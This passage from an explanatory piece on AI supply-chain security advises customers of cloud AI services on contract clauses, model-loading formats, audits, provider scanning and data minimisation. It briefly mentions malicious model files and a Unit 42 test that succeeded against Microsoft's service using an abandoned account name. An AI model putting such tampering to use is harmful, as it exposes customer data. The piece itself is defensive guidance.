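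> In systems that hold customer data, the supplier will load third-party models only from formats that cannot specify code to run. It will install fixes for serious loader flaws within 14 days of release. If a malicious model runs in a system that holds the customer's data, the supplier will tell the customer within 72 hours of discovering it.

The customer can't easily verify the first two promises, but an auditor could by comparing the supplier's AIBOM with the models and loaders on its servers. A small customer of a large cloud provider is unlikely to get either the clause or the audit, and will have to rely on the provider's published practices and certificates. HITRUST has a draft requirement on due diligence for AI providers, which could at least give such a customer a list of questions to ask.

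Hiep Dang of the security company HiddenLayer describes how its scanner checks open models for malicious code, known flaws and tampering before they join Microsoft's curated Azure AI collection. Customers don't have to do anything, and each model's description shows the result. But HiddenLayer sells the scanner, and a scan covers only the models that go through it. Unit 42's test with an abandoned account name succeeded on Microsoft's service. Customers should find out which models in a catalogue the provider has scanned, and apply their own format rule to any model they upload.

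The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) also makes companies that use AI services responsible for security and privacy controls within their own organisations. The most dependable of these controls is choosing what data to send. If the retailer removes names and card numbers from its text before sending it, a malicious file on the provider's servers can't expose them, whatever format the provider allows.
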